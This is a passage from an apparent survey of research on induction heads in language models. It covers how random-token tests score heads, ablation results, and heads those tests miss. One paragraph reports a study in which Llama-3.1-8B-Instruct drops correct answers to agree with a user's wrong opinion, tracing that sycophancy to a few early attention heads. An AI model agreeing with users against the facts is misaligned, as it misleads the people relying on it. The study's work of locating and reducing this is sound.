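Only the last rule scores the heads differently, and it gives lower scores to two heads that never attend to a wrong token. Reporting attention to each earlier copy separately would show which copy a head attends to most without counting that as an error.

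Some heads' attention to an earlier copy also depends on whether that copy is useful. Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third of the seven copies so that its word order no longer helped predict the later ones. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to that copy.

Saanum and Schulz then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times in a mixed order. At first, head 7 attended to successors from all the versions, but later it attended mostly to those from the current version. They suggest that the head learns from the context. However, the first appearance of each version has no earlier copy in the same order, so part of the change could occur even if the head followed a fixed rule.

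In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of choice on random tokens. They identified induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using a block of random tokens that appeared twice. They then gave the models sequences in which the same small set of tokens recurred in several fixed orders. For example, a sequence might mix the chunks "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second, so matching only "c" is not enough to predict which one comes next.

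All three models learned to predict these sequences. Several induction heads in later layers began to favour the successor from the correct chunk, while heads in earlier layers kept attending to successors from other chunks as well. All of these heads had received the same label in the initial test. The researchers reproduced their results in four other models, including Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B.

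The heads were also important for the models' predictions. When Saanum and colleagues replaced the output of every induction head with zeros, accuracy fell to chance in the two smaller models and dropped sharply in the largest. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

A second ablation experiment separated finding a match from choosing the right one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers removed head 13-4, a previous-token head in the layer before induction head 14-3. Head 14-3 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but almost completely lost its preference for the correct chunk. A test with only one earlier copy could therefore give head 14-3 a high score both before and after the ablation, even though its behaviour had changed substantially.

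Adaptive heads may overlap with heads that prefer long prefixes, because the preceding tokens often identify the correct chunk. Researchers could check this by running both tests on the same heads.

The same choice arises in natural sentences. Saanum and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a passage that mentioned San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco, then the Alamo again, and ended with "San". Head 19-3, which had adapted well on the random sequences, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". Head 2-3, which had not adapted, attended about equally to both. The researchers report a similar result over 32 prompts. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) also reports selective attention among repeated items in Llama-2-7B, with induction heads most active when the items appeared in the same order as in an earlier sentence.

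Oskin found cases in the novels where the preceding tokens could not explain which earlier occurrence of a word a head read from. The study compared 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word with a simple rule that selected the occurrence with the longest matching prefix. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads gave a prediction, they matched the model's next token and the rule did not. In roughly four-fifths of those cases, the occurrence the heads read from shared no preceding token with the current position.

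Many of these choices came from the same scene or concerned the same person or object. For example, in a scene about a chariot, the heads used "to tell the coach" to complete "to pay the". The study selected cases where the simple rule failed, so low overlap in the preceding words was expected. Still, random tokens have no scene or subject, so a test built from them cannot measure whether a head uses such information to choose among copies.

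### Block length, separators and the start token

Block length has received less direct study. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts heads with an induction score above 0.3 at a range of sequence lengths. At 128 tokens (a 64-token block and one copy), models with a built-in copying component had 4 such heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models. This comparison is between model designs, and the counts may differ at other lengths.

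Block length can affect a score even if the head's rule stays the same. Suppose a head ignores matches shorter than four tokens and is otherwise perfect. It misses the first three positions of the second copy, so it scores 0.85 on a 20-token block and 0.97 on a 100-token block. Longer blocks also contain more accidental repeats. If a researcher draws tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, roughly one 100-token block in ten will contain the same token twice. Drawing without replacement prevents these repeats, but a longer block still puts the target further from the query, and that distance alone could lower the score.

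A separator between the copies, such as the newline Feucht and colleagues use, moves both the induction target and the earlier copy of the current token one position further back. With a 50-token block, code that still checks 50 positions back for duplicate-token heads will measure induction instead.

The newline may also act as another attention sink. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the first newline's vector at layer 2 was 712 times as long as the median token's, compared with 614 times for BOS. Later newlines had vectors of nearly normal length. Such large vectors are typical of attention sinks, and the newline between two random blocks will often be the first in the text. If heads attend to it as a sink, a detector that excludes only BOS will still count that attention in its denominator. No published comparison appears to isolate the separator's effect on induction scores.

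Feucht and colleagues reduce the influence of sinks by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector (the content the head would copy from that token) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on BOS and 0.4 on the target, and the value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 1, the target's share rises from 0.40 to 0.87. The weighted scores are closer to what the head contributes to the model, but they are hard to compare with scores from tests that use plain attention weights.

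Olsson and colleagues noted that leaving out the start token can also lower some heads' scores. Oskin gives a possible reason. Spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed Mistral-7B more than switching the head off, at both layers tested. A head with no suitable token to receive its sink attention may add noise to the model's computation, although the first ordinary token can sometimes take over that role.

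*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares models trained with and without BOS. Models trained without it relied on soft matching, which combines evidence from contexts that match to different degrees. Models trained with it could use pseudocounts, a standard statistical method that treats every possible next token as if it had already occurred a few times, so a small number of real matches has less influence on the prediction. Training with BOS can therefore affect how a model learns to use repeated text, but this is a different question from how scores change when a detector removes BOS from a model that was trained with it.

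## What heads flagged on random tokens do in ordinary text

A high score on repeated random tokens shows that a head can do induction. Researchers usually want to know what the head contributes to processing articles or code, and the evidence on that is mixed. In GPT-2 small, some of the clearest induction heads also respond strongly to repetition in real text, but ordinary text seldom triggers them. Other heads with fairly high scores perform quite different functions.

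### Removing flagged heads on web text

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ran a direct test on OLMoE 1B-7B, an open model with 256 attention heads, by flagging heads on synthetic text, removing them, and measuring the damage on natural text. The synthetic text was 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with a planted "A B ... A" in which A and B were random tokens. Four heads attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as they would if they spread their attention evenly.

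Xu then set the outputs of these four heads to zero while the model processed passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Xu measured only positions where the correct next token had already appeared in the passage. As a control, Xu removed randomly chosen unflagged heads, taking the same number from each layer. Removing the flagged heads reduced top-1 accuracy (how often the model's first choice is correct) 7.5 times as much as removing the random heads, and lowered the logit of the correct token 13.5 times as much.

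Xu concludes that the heads found on synthetic text also do induction on real text. The control makes it unlikely that removing any four heads from those layers would have done similar damage. But it used only one random draw of heads, and draws can differ a lot. In a separate check on synthetic text, with a larger set of heads, Xu tried eight more random draws in OLMoE. The model's accuracy ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%, compared with 4.80% when it kept all its heads.

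The two ratios are also reported without the drops used to calculate them. A ratio of 7.5 could come from losses of 1.5 and 0.2 percentage points, which would be a minor effect, or from losses of 30 and 4 points, which would be a very large one.

On the synthetic sequences, the same comparison gave a ratio of only 1.4. Accuracy fell from 4.80% to zero without the flagged heads and to 1.30% without the random ones. Xu suggests the ratio was low because the random heads came from layers with many other heads related to induction. The low baseline also limited the ratio, because removing the flagged heads could lower accuracy by at most 4.80 points, and removing the random heads lowered it by 3.50. The flagged heads may therefore be just as important on the synthetic text as on the web text.

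The positions chosen in the web text make the result less specific to induction. The next token had to appear earlier in the passage, but it did not have to follow the same word both times. In "Anna met Tom, and later Tom", the second "Tom" qualifies even though it follows "later" and the first follows "met". Any head that raises the probability of recently used words would help predict the next token at such positions.

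The study, a single-author preprint, reports an effect in the same direction in Pythia 410M but gives no figures for it. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that heads flagged on synthetic text help a model predict repeated words in web text, but they don't show how much of the heads' function this is.

Kissane and colleagues found more specific evidence of induction in ordinary text. Their sparse autoencoders produced hundreds of features that each represent a particular token as the one expected next by induction. One feature they examined closely, in a two-layer model, activates when "board" would come next by induction, for example at the second "black" in a passage that has already mentioned a blackboard.

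A million tokens of text contained 68 places where the repeated pattern occurred but the "board" induction feature stayed inactive. All 68 were checked by hand, and "board" was judged not to be a sensible prediction in any of them, often because the text contained a stronger induction match for another token. The attention layer in this model therefore does induction on real text but doesn't respond to some literal repeats. However, the feature belongs to the whole layer, so this doesn't show how any single head's activity is split between induction and other behavior.

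### The fallback argument

A head's induction score on random tokens may not predict what it does in ordinary text, mainly because some heads may perform induction only when the text contains nothing else they respond to. A head's usual function might depend on grammar, meaning or topic, which random tokens lack. Such a head would correctly score high on the test text even though induction is not its usual function.

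The heads involved in indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small are a test of this argument. In Wang and colleagues' random-token tests, heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 were all in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so all four would count as induction heads under the behavioural definition.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are the two induction heads that act at the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They contribute to the answer indirectly. Another group, the S-Inhibition heads, uses their output to make later heads attend less to "John".

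Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are among those later heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers. At the final "to", they attend to "Mary" and raise its probability. This doesn't fit the induction template. The earlier "to" occurs in "went to the store", so a head doing induction would attend to "the" and promote it instead of "Mary".

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports induction scores for these heads on a scale where a perfect induction head scores 1.

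| Head in GPT-2 small | Induction score | Role in IOI sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.93 | Induction head |
| 6.9 | 0.92 | Induction head |
| 7.10 | 0.90 | Outside the known circuit |
| 9.9 | 0.45 | Name mover |
| 9.6 | 0.44 | Name mover |
| 10.0 | 0.35 | Name mover |

A cut-off of 0.5 would separate the induction heads from the name movers, while a cut-off at the top 10% groups them together, so some of the confusion comes from the cut-off rather than the test text. But no cut-off would make the score a good guide to which heads matter for this task, because head 7.10 scores almost as high as heads 5.5 and 6.9 and has no known role in the task.

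The name movers behave as the fallback argument predicts. They do a fair amount of induction on random tokens, but in IOI sentences, where induction is also possible, they move names instead. IOI sentences are a narrow test, written to a template, so they don't show which behaviour is more common in ordinary text. There, a name mover might do induction on many repeats and move names only when a name should come next.

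A better test of the argument would add repetition to natural text. A head with a richer function could then still perform that function, so a lack of alternatives would not explain any switch to induction.

### Repeating real text

In a test of this kind, Adler and colleagues measured how far a head's output in a particular passage differs from its usual output for the same words. They call this difference the mean-field deviation.

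To calculate the usual output, they ran each model on up to two million tokens of OpenWebText. For each head, they recorded how much attention one type of token, such as "green", usually gives to another, such as "tea", when both are present. They also recorded the average content that the head copies from each type. The head's predicted output in a new passage combines these averages for the tokens present, and the deviation compares it with the actual output:

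$$\hat{z} = \sum_{t} \hat{A}_{t}\,\mu_{t}, \qquad D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat{z})$$

Here $t$ runs over the token types in the passage, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the usual attention from the current type to type $t$, rescaled so that the values sum to 1. The average content copied from type $t$ is $\mu_t$, and $z$ is the head's actual output. The deviation is 0 if the actual and predicted outputs point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The prediction ignores word order and separately tracks only the 1,000 most common token types, which cover about two-thirds of the positions in the text.

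For example, suppose an induction head at "green" usually puts nearly all its attention on the start token, so the predicted output is close to the head's resting output. If an earlier "green tea" leads the head to attend to "tea" instead, its output changes and the deviation rises. If "green" has not occurred before, the head attends mostly to the start token and the deviation stays low. A high deviation therefore means the head is responding to something particular about the passage, but it doesn't show what.

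Adler and colleagues made the repeated text by placing a 128-token chunk of OpenWebText twice in a row after a start token. The second copy has the vocabulary, grammar and topic of real text, and each of its tokens has an exact earlier match. Over 500 such sequences, GPT-2 small's loss dropped sharply at the start of the second copy, and the average deviation of its heads rose sharply. Tokens with a larger rise in deviation also tended to have a larger drop in loss.

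On ordinary text, the induction heads' deviations were in the bottom third of the 144 heads. In the second copy of the repeated text, four of them (5.1, 7.2, 7.10 and 6.9) had the largest increases in deviation over ordinary text of any heads, each between 0.48 and 0.64.

A head with a rare trigger would produce results like these. Suppose a head has a deviation of 0.7 when it does induction and 0.05 when it doesn't. If it does induction at 5% of positions in ordinary text, its average deviation is about 0.08. If it does so at 95% of positions in the second copy, its average is about 0.67. The head follows the same rule on both texts, but its trigger occurs far more often in the second copy.

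The four heads showed neither of the two signs expected of a head that does induction only as a fallback. Such a head would usually have a high deviation on ordinary text, because it would be performing its main function there. It could also continue that function in the second copy, since the words and grammar are the same. The four heads' label seems to describe a real response to repetition in real text, even though ordinary text rarely produces that response.

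The results are less informative about the name movers. Of the groups of heads that Adler and colleagues examined, only the induction heads and a group that carries information about position responded consistently to repetition. The fallback argument could still hold for some of the others.

Head 2.7, one of the positional heads, had the largest fall in deviation of any head, from 0.395 on ordinary text to 0.166 on repeated text. It attends mostly to the start token, and its attention there grows with distance into the text, so its output indicates the current position. Adler and colleagues suggest that such a head becomes more predictable when repetition is the only structure in the text, but this is unconvincing because a repeated chunk of real text has plenty of other structure. Token position might account for some of the fall, because every measurement on the repeated text came from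 the second copy, well away from the start. Whatever its cause, the fall shows that repetition doesn't raise the deviation of every head, so the large increases in the induction heads are not just a general effect of unusual text.

### What a low deviation can hide

A head with a low deviation can still be active. Duplicate-token heads are near the bottom of a related ranking even when they are active, because their attention to earlier copies of the current token is easy to predict from the token types alone. An induction head could likewise have a second function that depends only on which words are present, and this measure would miss it.

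The measure also misses some use of context. In GPT-2 small, the average deviation over all heads was 0.29 on both ordinary text and random tokens without repetition, and 0.46 on random tokens with a repeated sequence. But shuffling the earlier tokens raised the model's loss by 2.53 on the ordinary text and 0.20 on the random tokens, so the model was using context in the ordinary text.

The heads' ranks also depend on when the averaging is done. The bottom-third result comes from measuring the deviation at each position and then taking the mean. For a second ranking, Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output over all occurrences of a token type before comparing it with the prediction. In that ranking, heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 came 9th, 15th and 17th out of 144 on ordinary text.

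The second ranking subtracts the part of a head's output that is common to all token types. This probably removes much of what the head outputs when it is inactive and gives more weight to the few positions where it is active, much as excluding the start token does for an induction score.

The two rankings differ even more for head 15.0 in Gemma-2-2B. Its induction score on random tokens is 0.94, the highest of the model's 208 heads. On ordinary text, it ranks 203rd when the deviation is measured position by position and third in the type-averaged ranking.

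Adler and colleagues used the type-averaged deviation to compare every head's score on random tokens with its behaviour on ordinary text at 19 points in the training of Pythia-160M. They found no significant correlation early in training. The rank correlation reached 0.71 around the time induction heads formed and then declined. They attribute the decline to the later growth of other heads that respond to context. In the fully trained Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.45. A high random-token score is therefore a moderately good sign that a head responds to context in ordinary text, but many heads do so without scoring highly.

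Repeated natural text is still unusual, because very few articles repeat 128 tokens word for word. By the end of the second copy, each token follows a match of more than 100 tokens. These long matches suit head 5.1, which had the largest rise at the start of the second copy. Kissane and colleagues found that this head needs a match of at least two tokens. The test shows that such a head can respond strongly to real words, but not how often it would act on the short, scattered repeats in a typical news article.

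### Behaviours that are real but partial

Controlled inputs can also reveal a real behaviour that is only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues describe three examples from Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. They didn't select these heads with random tokens, but the heads raise the same question about how far a result on narrow inputs applies to ordinary text.

Earlier research had found that the first head helps compute the width of a line of text by counting the characters since the last line break. When Luger and colleagues looked at its attention over a broad dataset, they found three behaviours:

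- It attends from a line break to an earlier line break, as the earlier research had found.
- It attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends between the two tokens of a year, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776.

These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers viewed. The head's internal vectors also formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, and the researchers are fairly confident that the three are unrelated. A detector for line width would have labelled this head accurately but missed the other two behaviours.

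The year behaviour also shows why controlled inputs remain useful. When the researchers changed only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The examples they had browsed suggested that it would respond to any year from 1000 to 1999.

Earlier work had shown that, on multiple-choice questions, the second head finds the correct answer and copies its label. None of the passages that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. In the passages that Luger and colleagues examined, including a sentiment classification and a dialogue, the head seemed to find and copy content that the model had marked as relevant.

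They think this is probably one general behaviour, with multiple-choice questions as a special case. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and could not define the behaviour precisely enough to test it on the rest.

An induction label could be incomplete in two ways. The head might have other, unrelated functions, as the line-width head does. Or induction on identical tokens might be one case of a broader rule. This seems to be true of a head that Luger and colleagues found, which matches line endings by sound as well as repeating exact tokens. In this second case, the label would be too narrow but would still describe the right kind of function.

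The third head attends mostly between the names of places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", where one of the five cities was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. This would happen about 20% of the time if the head's attention didn't depend on which country each city was in.

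The weights also supported this account. The head compares a query vector for the country with a key vector for each city. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was −0.47 for cities in that country and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore suppresses attention to the country's own cities, which the researchers call same-set suppression.

The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the passages that activated the head had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned only places from the same region. Many were hard to classify. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places.

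Ordinary text can be hard to interpret from the attention pattern alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the vector at "a", taken from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. This result fits same-set suppression, but a template based on the words in the text would have counted the attention to "a" as a miss.

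The 98% result shows how reliably the head performs same-set suppression on sentences designed to test it, but not how much of the head's work consists of that suppression. Similarly, an induction score of 0.93 on repeated random tokens doesn't measure how much of a head's work is induction.

### How many heads have several functions

Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. If this is right, a detector that gives each head a single label will leave out part of what most heads do.

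To make the estimate, they used the sparse autoencoder's weights to measure how much of each feature came from each head. For each of the 144 heads, they then examined by hand the text that activated the ten features most strongly linked to it. Heads in the first four layers mostly had features for syntax and for particular words or word pairs, while those in the middle layers had more abstract ones.

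The estimate depends on human judgement about which roles count as unrelated, and this can be difficult to decide. For the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5, different features were active for multiple-choice questions and for sentiment classification, even though Luger and colleagues think the head was probably doing the same thing in both cases. Someone counting features might reasonably have given it several roles, so estimates based on features could be too high.

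The estimate could also be too low. A list of ten features may leave out a role that a head performs only occasionally. The autoencoders may also miss some functions, or capture them only in features that nobody could interpret. In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's real output with the autoencoders' reconstructions preserved between 76% and 99% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and human reviewers could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled.

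The figure is best read as a rough estimate for one small model. It supports the view that most heads have more than one function, but it doesn't show how much each function contributes, so a head with ten functions might still perform induction most of the time it is active.

### High scores and reliance

Even if a head does induction in ordinary text, the model may not need that head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, studied this by training some models on added text that resembles the standard detector's test. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, and added snippets to the training data for some of them. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of adding a snippet before each natural sequence began at 50% and fell steadily to zero during training. Models of the same size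 used the same amount of training computation with or without the snippets.

The snippets reliably increased the activity of induction heads but did not consistently improve few-shot performance, which is how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. On standard benchmarks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 23.9 with the snippets and 23.6 without. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising words.

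Sabry and Belz then removed the top-scoring 2% of induction heads in each layer, presumably one head per layer, since the models had only 12 to 24. Removing these heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, so the scores identified heads that the models used. But performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models concentrate induction in a few important heads, while training on the snippets spreads it over more heads that can partly replace one another.

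Comparing induction scores can therefore be a poor way to tell which of two models depends more on its top induction heads. The models trained on snippets had more induction activity, but their performance fell less when those heads were removed. They might still rely just as much on induction overall, because the remaining heads could continue to do it. Removing progressively more heads from each model would help show whether this is the case.

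The evidence that high-scoring heads matter is stronger for models trained in the usual way. Sabry and Belz cite work by Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing a small fraction of these heads cut the benefit of few-shot examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks and also reduced it on language tasks. But few-shot prompts repeat a fixed format, so they probably trigger induction heads more often than most prose does. The same heads could matter much less to a model's predictions in a novel or a news article.

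## Heads that the random-token test misses

In a doubled block of random tokens, the only connection between the two copies is that they contain the same tokens in the same order. The block has no translations, rhymes or lists, so a head that links a French word to its English translation, or the third item of one list to the third item of another, has nothing to link and will probably attend to the start token. Its induction score can then be close to zero even if the model depends on it in real text.

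The induction template also causes misses, because it counts only attention to a token that followed an exact copy of the current one. Suppose one line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", a word that has not appeared before. The template has no target at "gleam", so a head that matches the rhyme gets no credit for it. Running the detector on poetry would provide rhymes for the head to match, but the template would still not count those matches.

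Some of these heads will still pass the test. Two copies of a token share a sound and a meaning, so a head that compares sounds or meanings may also respond to exact repeats. *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that some heads Olsson and colleagues had flagged as induction heads also tracked corresponding words between translations of a sentence, an ability the random tokens did not reveal. The test is more likely to miss heads that need something a random block lacks, such as a line ending or a word made of several tokens.

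### Scoring heads that copy whole words

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words. A tokenizer may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A model could copy these tokens one at a time, as a person copies a string of meaningless letters, using what the researchers call token induction heads. Or it could copy the meaning of the whole word and then produce its tokens, using what they call concept induction heads. They call this account the dual-route model of induction, after a theory that people read both by sounding out letters and by recognising whole words.

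They found concept heads by intervening on the model:

1. They wrote a clean prompt with a run of random tokens, the word "waxwing", a newline, the same random tokens again and then "w".
2. They made a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the newline with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy.
3. They took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the clean prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt.
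4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

The concept-copying score of a head $h$ is the average rise:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{c}\big[P_h(c_2) - P(c_2)\big]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word or name $c$, $P$ is its probability in the corrupted prompt, and $P_h$ is its probability after the insertion. The average covers 1,024 names and other entities from a dataset of factual statements.

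The score uses the second token because the inserted output comes from the position before "w". A head that carried only the next token would help predict "w", which the prompt already supplies. To help predict "ax" one step later, a head must carry more of the word. For the token-copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the rise in the first token's probability. They also checked whether any heads copy several arbitrary tokens at once. Some raised the probability of a second random token, but the largest such effects were at most a third as large as those for entities.

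The method still relies on an exact match, because the same random tokens come before "waxwing" and before the final "w". It can detect heads that copy a whole word after an exact match, but it may miss heads that find the earlier passage by its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b, which suggests two distinct roles. But the effects of single heads were tiny. In Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 had the highest concept-copying score, 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point of probability. The next head scored roughly a tenth of that. One head's output may have little effect in a prompt where the other heads have nothing to copy, so the experiments that removed many heads together are stronger evidence.

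### Why concept heads attend to the last token

Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last token of a word is the first position with access to the whole word. Earlier research found that models tend to store information about the whole word there.

Feucht and colleagues give the example of "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When a phrase containing "the windowpane" repeats and the model reaches "the" again, the token heads attend to the earlier "window" and the concept heads attend to the earlier "ane". An induction template marks only "window" as correct, so it counts the concept heads' attention as a miss.

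Two attention scores measure this, both weighted by the length of the value vectors. The next-token score is the usual induction score on random tokens. The last-token score measures attention to the last token of an entity that is two to five tokens long. In Llama-2-7b, the next-token score correlated with token copying at 0.63, and the last-token score correlated with concept copying at 0.44. The correlations were significant in all four models.

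Squaring the correlations shows that attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying and 19% in concept copying. A last-token template would therefore help a detector find concept heads, but only roughly. One difficulty is that a head may spread its attention over a word's tokens, since the model may guess the word before the last token, as it might guess "windowpane" after "window" and "p".

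If a word is a single token, its first and last tokens are the same, so a concept head copying it could look exactly like a token induction head. How often the template misses concept heads in real text therefore depends partly on how the tokenizer splits words.

### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second, matching list, and asked for the last item of the second list. Depending on the task, the second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies. In one version, the items to copy were random tokens. They removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 documents from the Pile.

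The results for Llama-2-7b separated the two kinds clearly.

| Task | Without top token heads | Without top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

General damage to the model would not produce opposite effects on random tokens and translation. The result supports using the random-token test to find heads for verbatim copying, but also shows that Llama-2-7b can translate these words without many of the heads the test would favour. The model could still copy English after either removal, presumably because either kind of head can do it.

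The separation was weaker in some of the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that the two kinds of induction may be partly fused in that model, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. If so, a random-token test may miss fewer of the heads that handle meaning in Pythia than in Llama.

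Removing token heads also changed how the models copied sentences. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b a literary sentence twice and let it continue. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. After they removed the top 32 token heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, the model paraphrased it. For example, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as one equivalent line.

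These are only a few examples. The researchers chose 32 heads because removing that many changed the copying without stopping it. Llama-3-8b was the only model whose rewritten code was equivalent to the original. Pythia-6.9b strayed much further from the sentence, but copied more faithfully when the researchers removed only 16 heads and supplied more of the opening. The paraphrases show that a model can keep much of a sentence's meaning without its main verbatim-copying heads, but not how reliably it does so.

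A translation experiment gives more direct evidence of what concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues recorded the heads' outputs as Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them as the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had supplied the meaning without changing the output language.

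### Matching by sound

The poetry head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 matches lines by sound. In one passage, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

To find out why, they broke the attention weight down into interactions between features of the two positions. An ordinary induction head pairs a feature for "the current token is X" with one for "the token after X". The poetry head has the same structure but matches a sound instead of a token. In that head, a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with one for a line break after an "ee" sound.

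The head reads the line break and promotes another line break, just as a literal induction head would. The fuzziness is entirely in the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The test for concept heads targets nearly the reverse behaviour, since it matches exact tokens and looks for a head that copies a whole word. A detector designed for one of these behaviours could easily miss the other.

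The copying half of Olsson and colleagues' test might still detect the poetry head, because that half uses unrepeated tokens and doesn't require a literal match. If the poetry head copies most tokens as faithfully as it copies line breaks, it could pass that half but score poorly on prefix matching.

Luger and colleagues also found heads that match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, and items in the same position in two lists. They say their induction score does not track fuzzy induction because it compares only tokens. That score already uses ordinary text, so the template causes these misses. A fuzzy head can still have a nonzero score. The poetry head, for example, also does some literal induction, such as after a repeated "I'm".

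In Claude Haiku 3.5, the early induction heads often copy literally, while those in the middle and later layers tend to be fuzzier. Feucht and colleagues instead found concept heads mostly in the early-to-middle layers, with token heads more scattered and more likely to appear late. The two teams studied different models and different kinds of non-literal induction, so the findings don't contradict each other. But a head's depth doesn't reliably indicate whether its induction is literal. Luger and colleagues give no counts of fuzzy heads by layer.

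### Heads that depend on distant text

To search for fuzzy heads, researchers start by guessing what the heads match. A causal test can measure whether a head uses distant text at all, without that guess. Variengien describes such a test in a comment on *Some common confusion about induction heads*, replying to a reader who asked whether some heads might do induction in real text but stay inactive on random sequences.

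A team in REMIX, a programme of interpretability research similar to Redwood Research's own work on induction heads and IOI, found that some heads in GPT-2 small had low induction scores but were sensitive to changes in distant context. For each head, the team replaced the distant part of its input with text from an unrelated passage and measured how much the model's in-context loss rose.

Variengien expected the work to become public soon, but no published version appears to exist. The comment doesn't identify the heads or give their number or scores. It is also unclear whether they do a looser form of induction or something else, such as tracking the topic. The finding is plausible, but nobody can check it from the comment alone.

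*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads that carry information from earlier text even when they have no literal match to copy. The researchers used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They replaced each head's output with its output from a prompt without the opinion and measured how far the model's preference moved back to the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small set of early heads carried the opinion. Removing them greatly reduced the model's tendency to agree with the user, with little loss of accuracy on the original questions.

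In the main version of the experiment, the heads could have used literal induction. The user wrote "I believe the answer is (B)", and the prompt ended with the same words up to the bracket, so a head could match them and copy "B". But Chen and colleagues also tried opinions that described the answer without using any of its tokens, and the same heads carried the information. A block of random tokens contains no opinions, so a head's score on it cannot show whether the head has this role.

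The test can also miss part of what a detected head does. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) studied two induction heads in a two-layer model on OpenWebText. They fed the heads information from unrelated passages, except along the routes that a proposed explanation treated as important, and checked how well this preserved the model's loss on each token. The simple two-head explanation accounted for 28.2% of the heads' effect. Adding other routes, including those for longer matches, raised this to 55.2%.

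Much of the remaining error came from a behaviour called parroting. One of the heads also attended to earlier tokens that were generally likely to recur, whether or not the preceding token matched. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, for example, this head helped the model predict the first part of his surname again. Including the routes for parroting raised the explained share to 73.5%. Words in a random block have no such tendency to recur, so an induction score does not detect this behaviour.

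### How much the test misses

In each of the four models that Feucht and colleagues studied, a few heads seemed to do both token and concept induction. Whether the random-token test finds such a head can depend on the cut-off. Head 13.23, one of the top concept heads, had a next-token score of about 0.20, so a cut-off of 0.15 would include it but a cut-off of 0.3 would miss it. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b ranked third for token copying but also attended to the last tokens of words. The researchers suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a whole word.

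A head's position on this scale can also change during training. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so a detector might flag a head in an early version of a model and miss it in the final one. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

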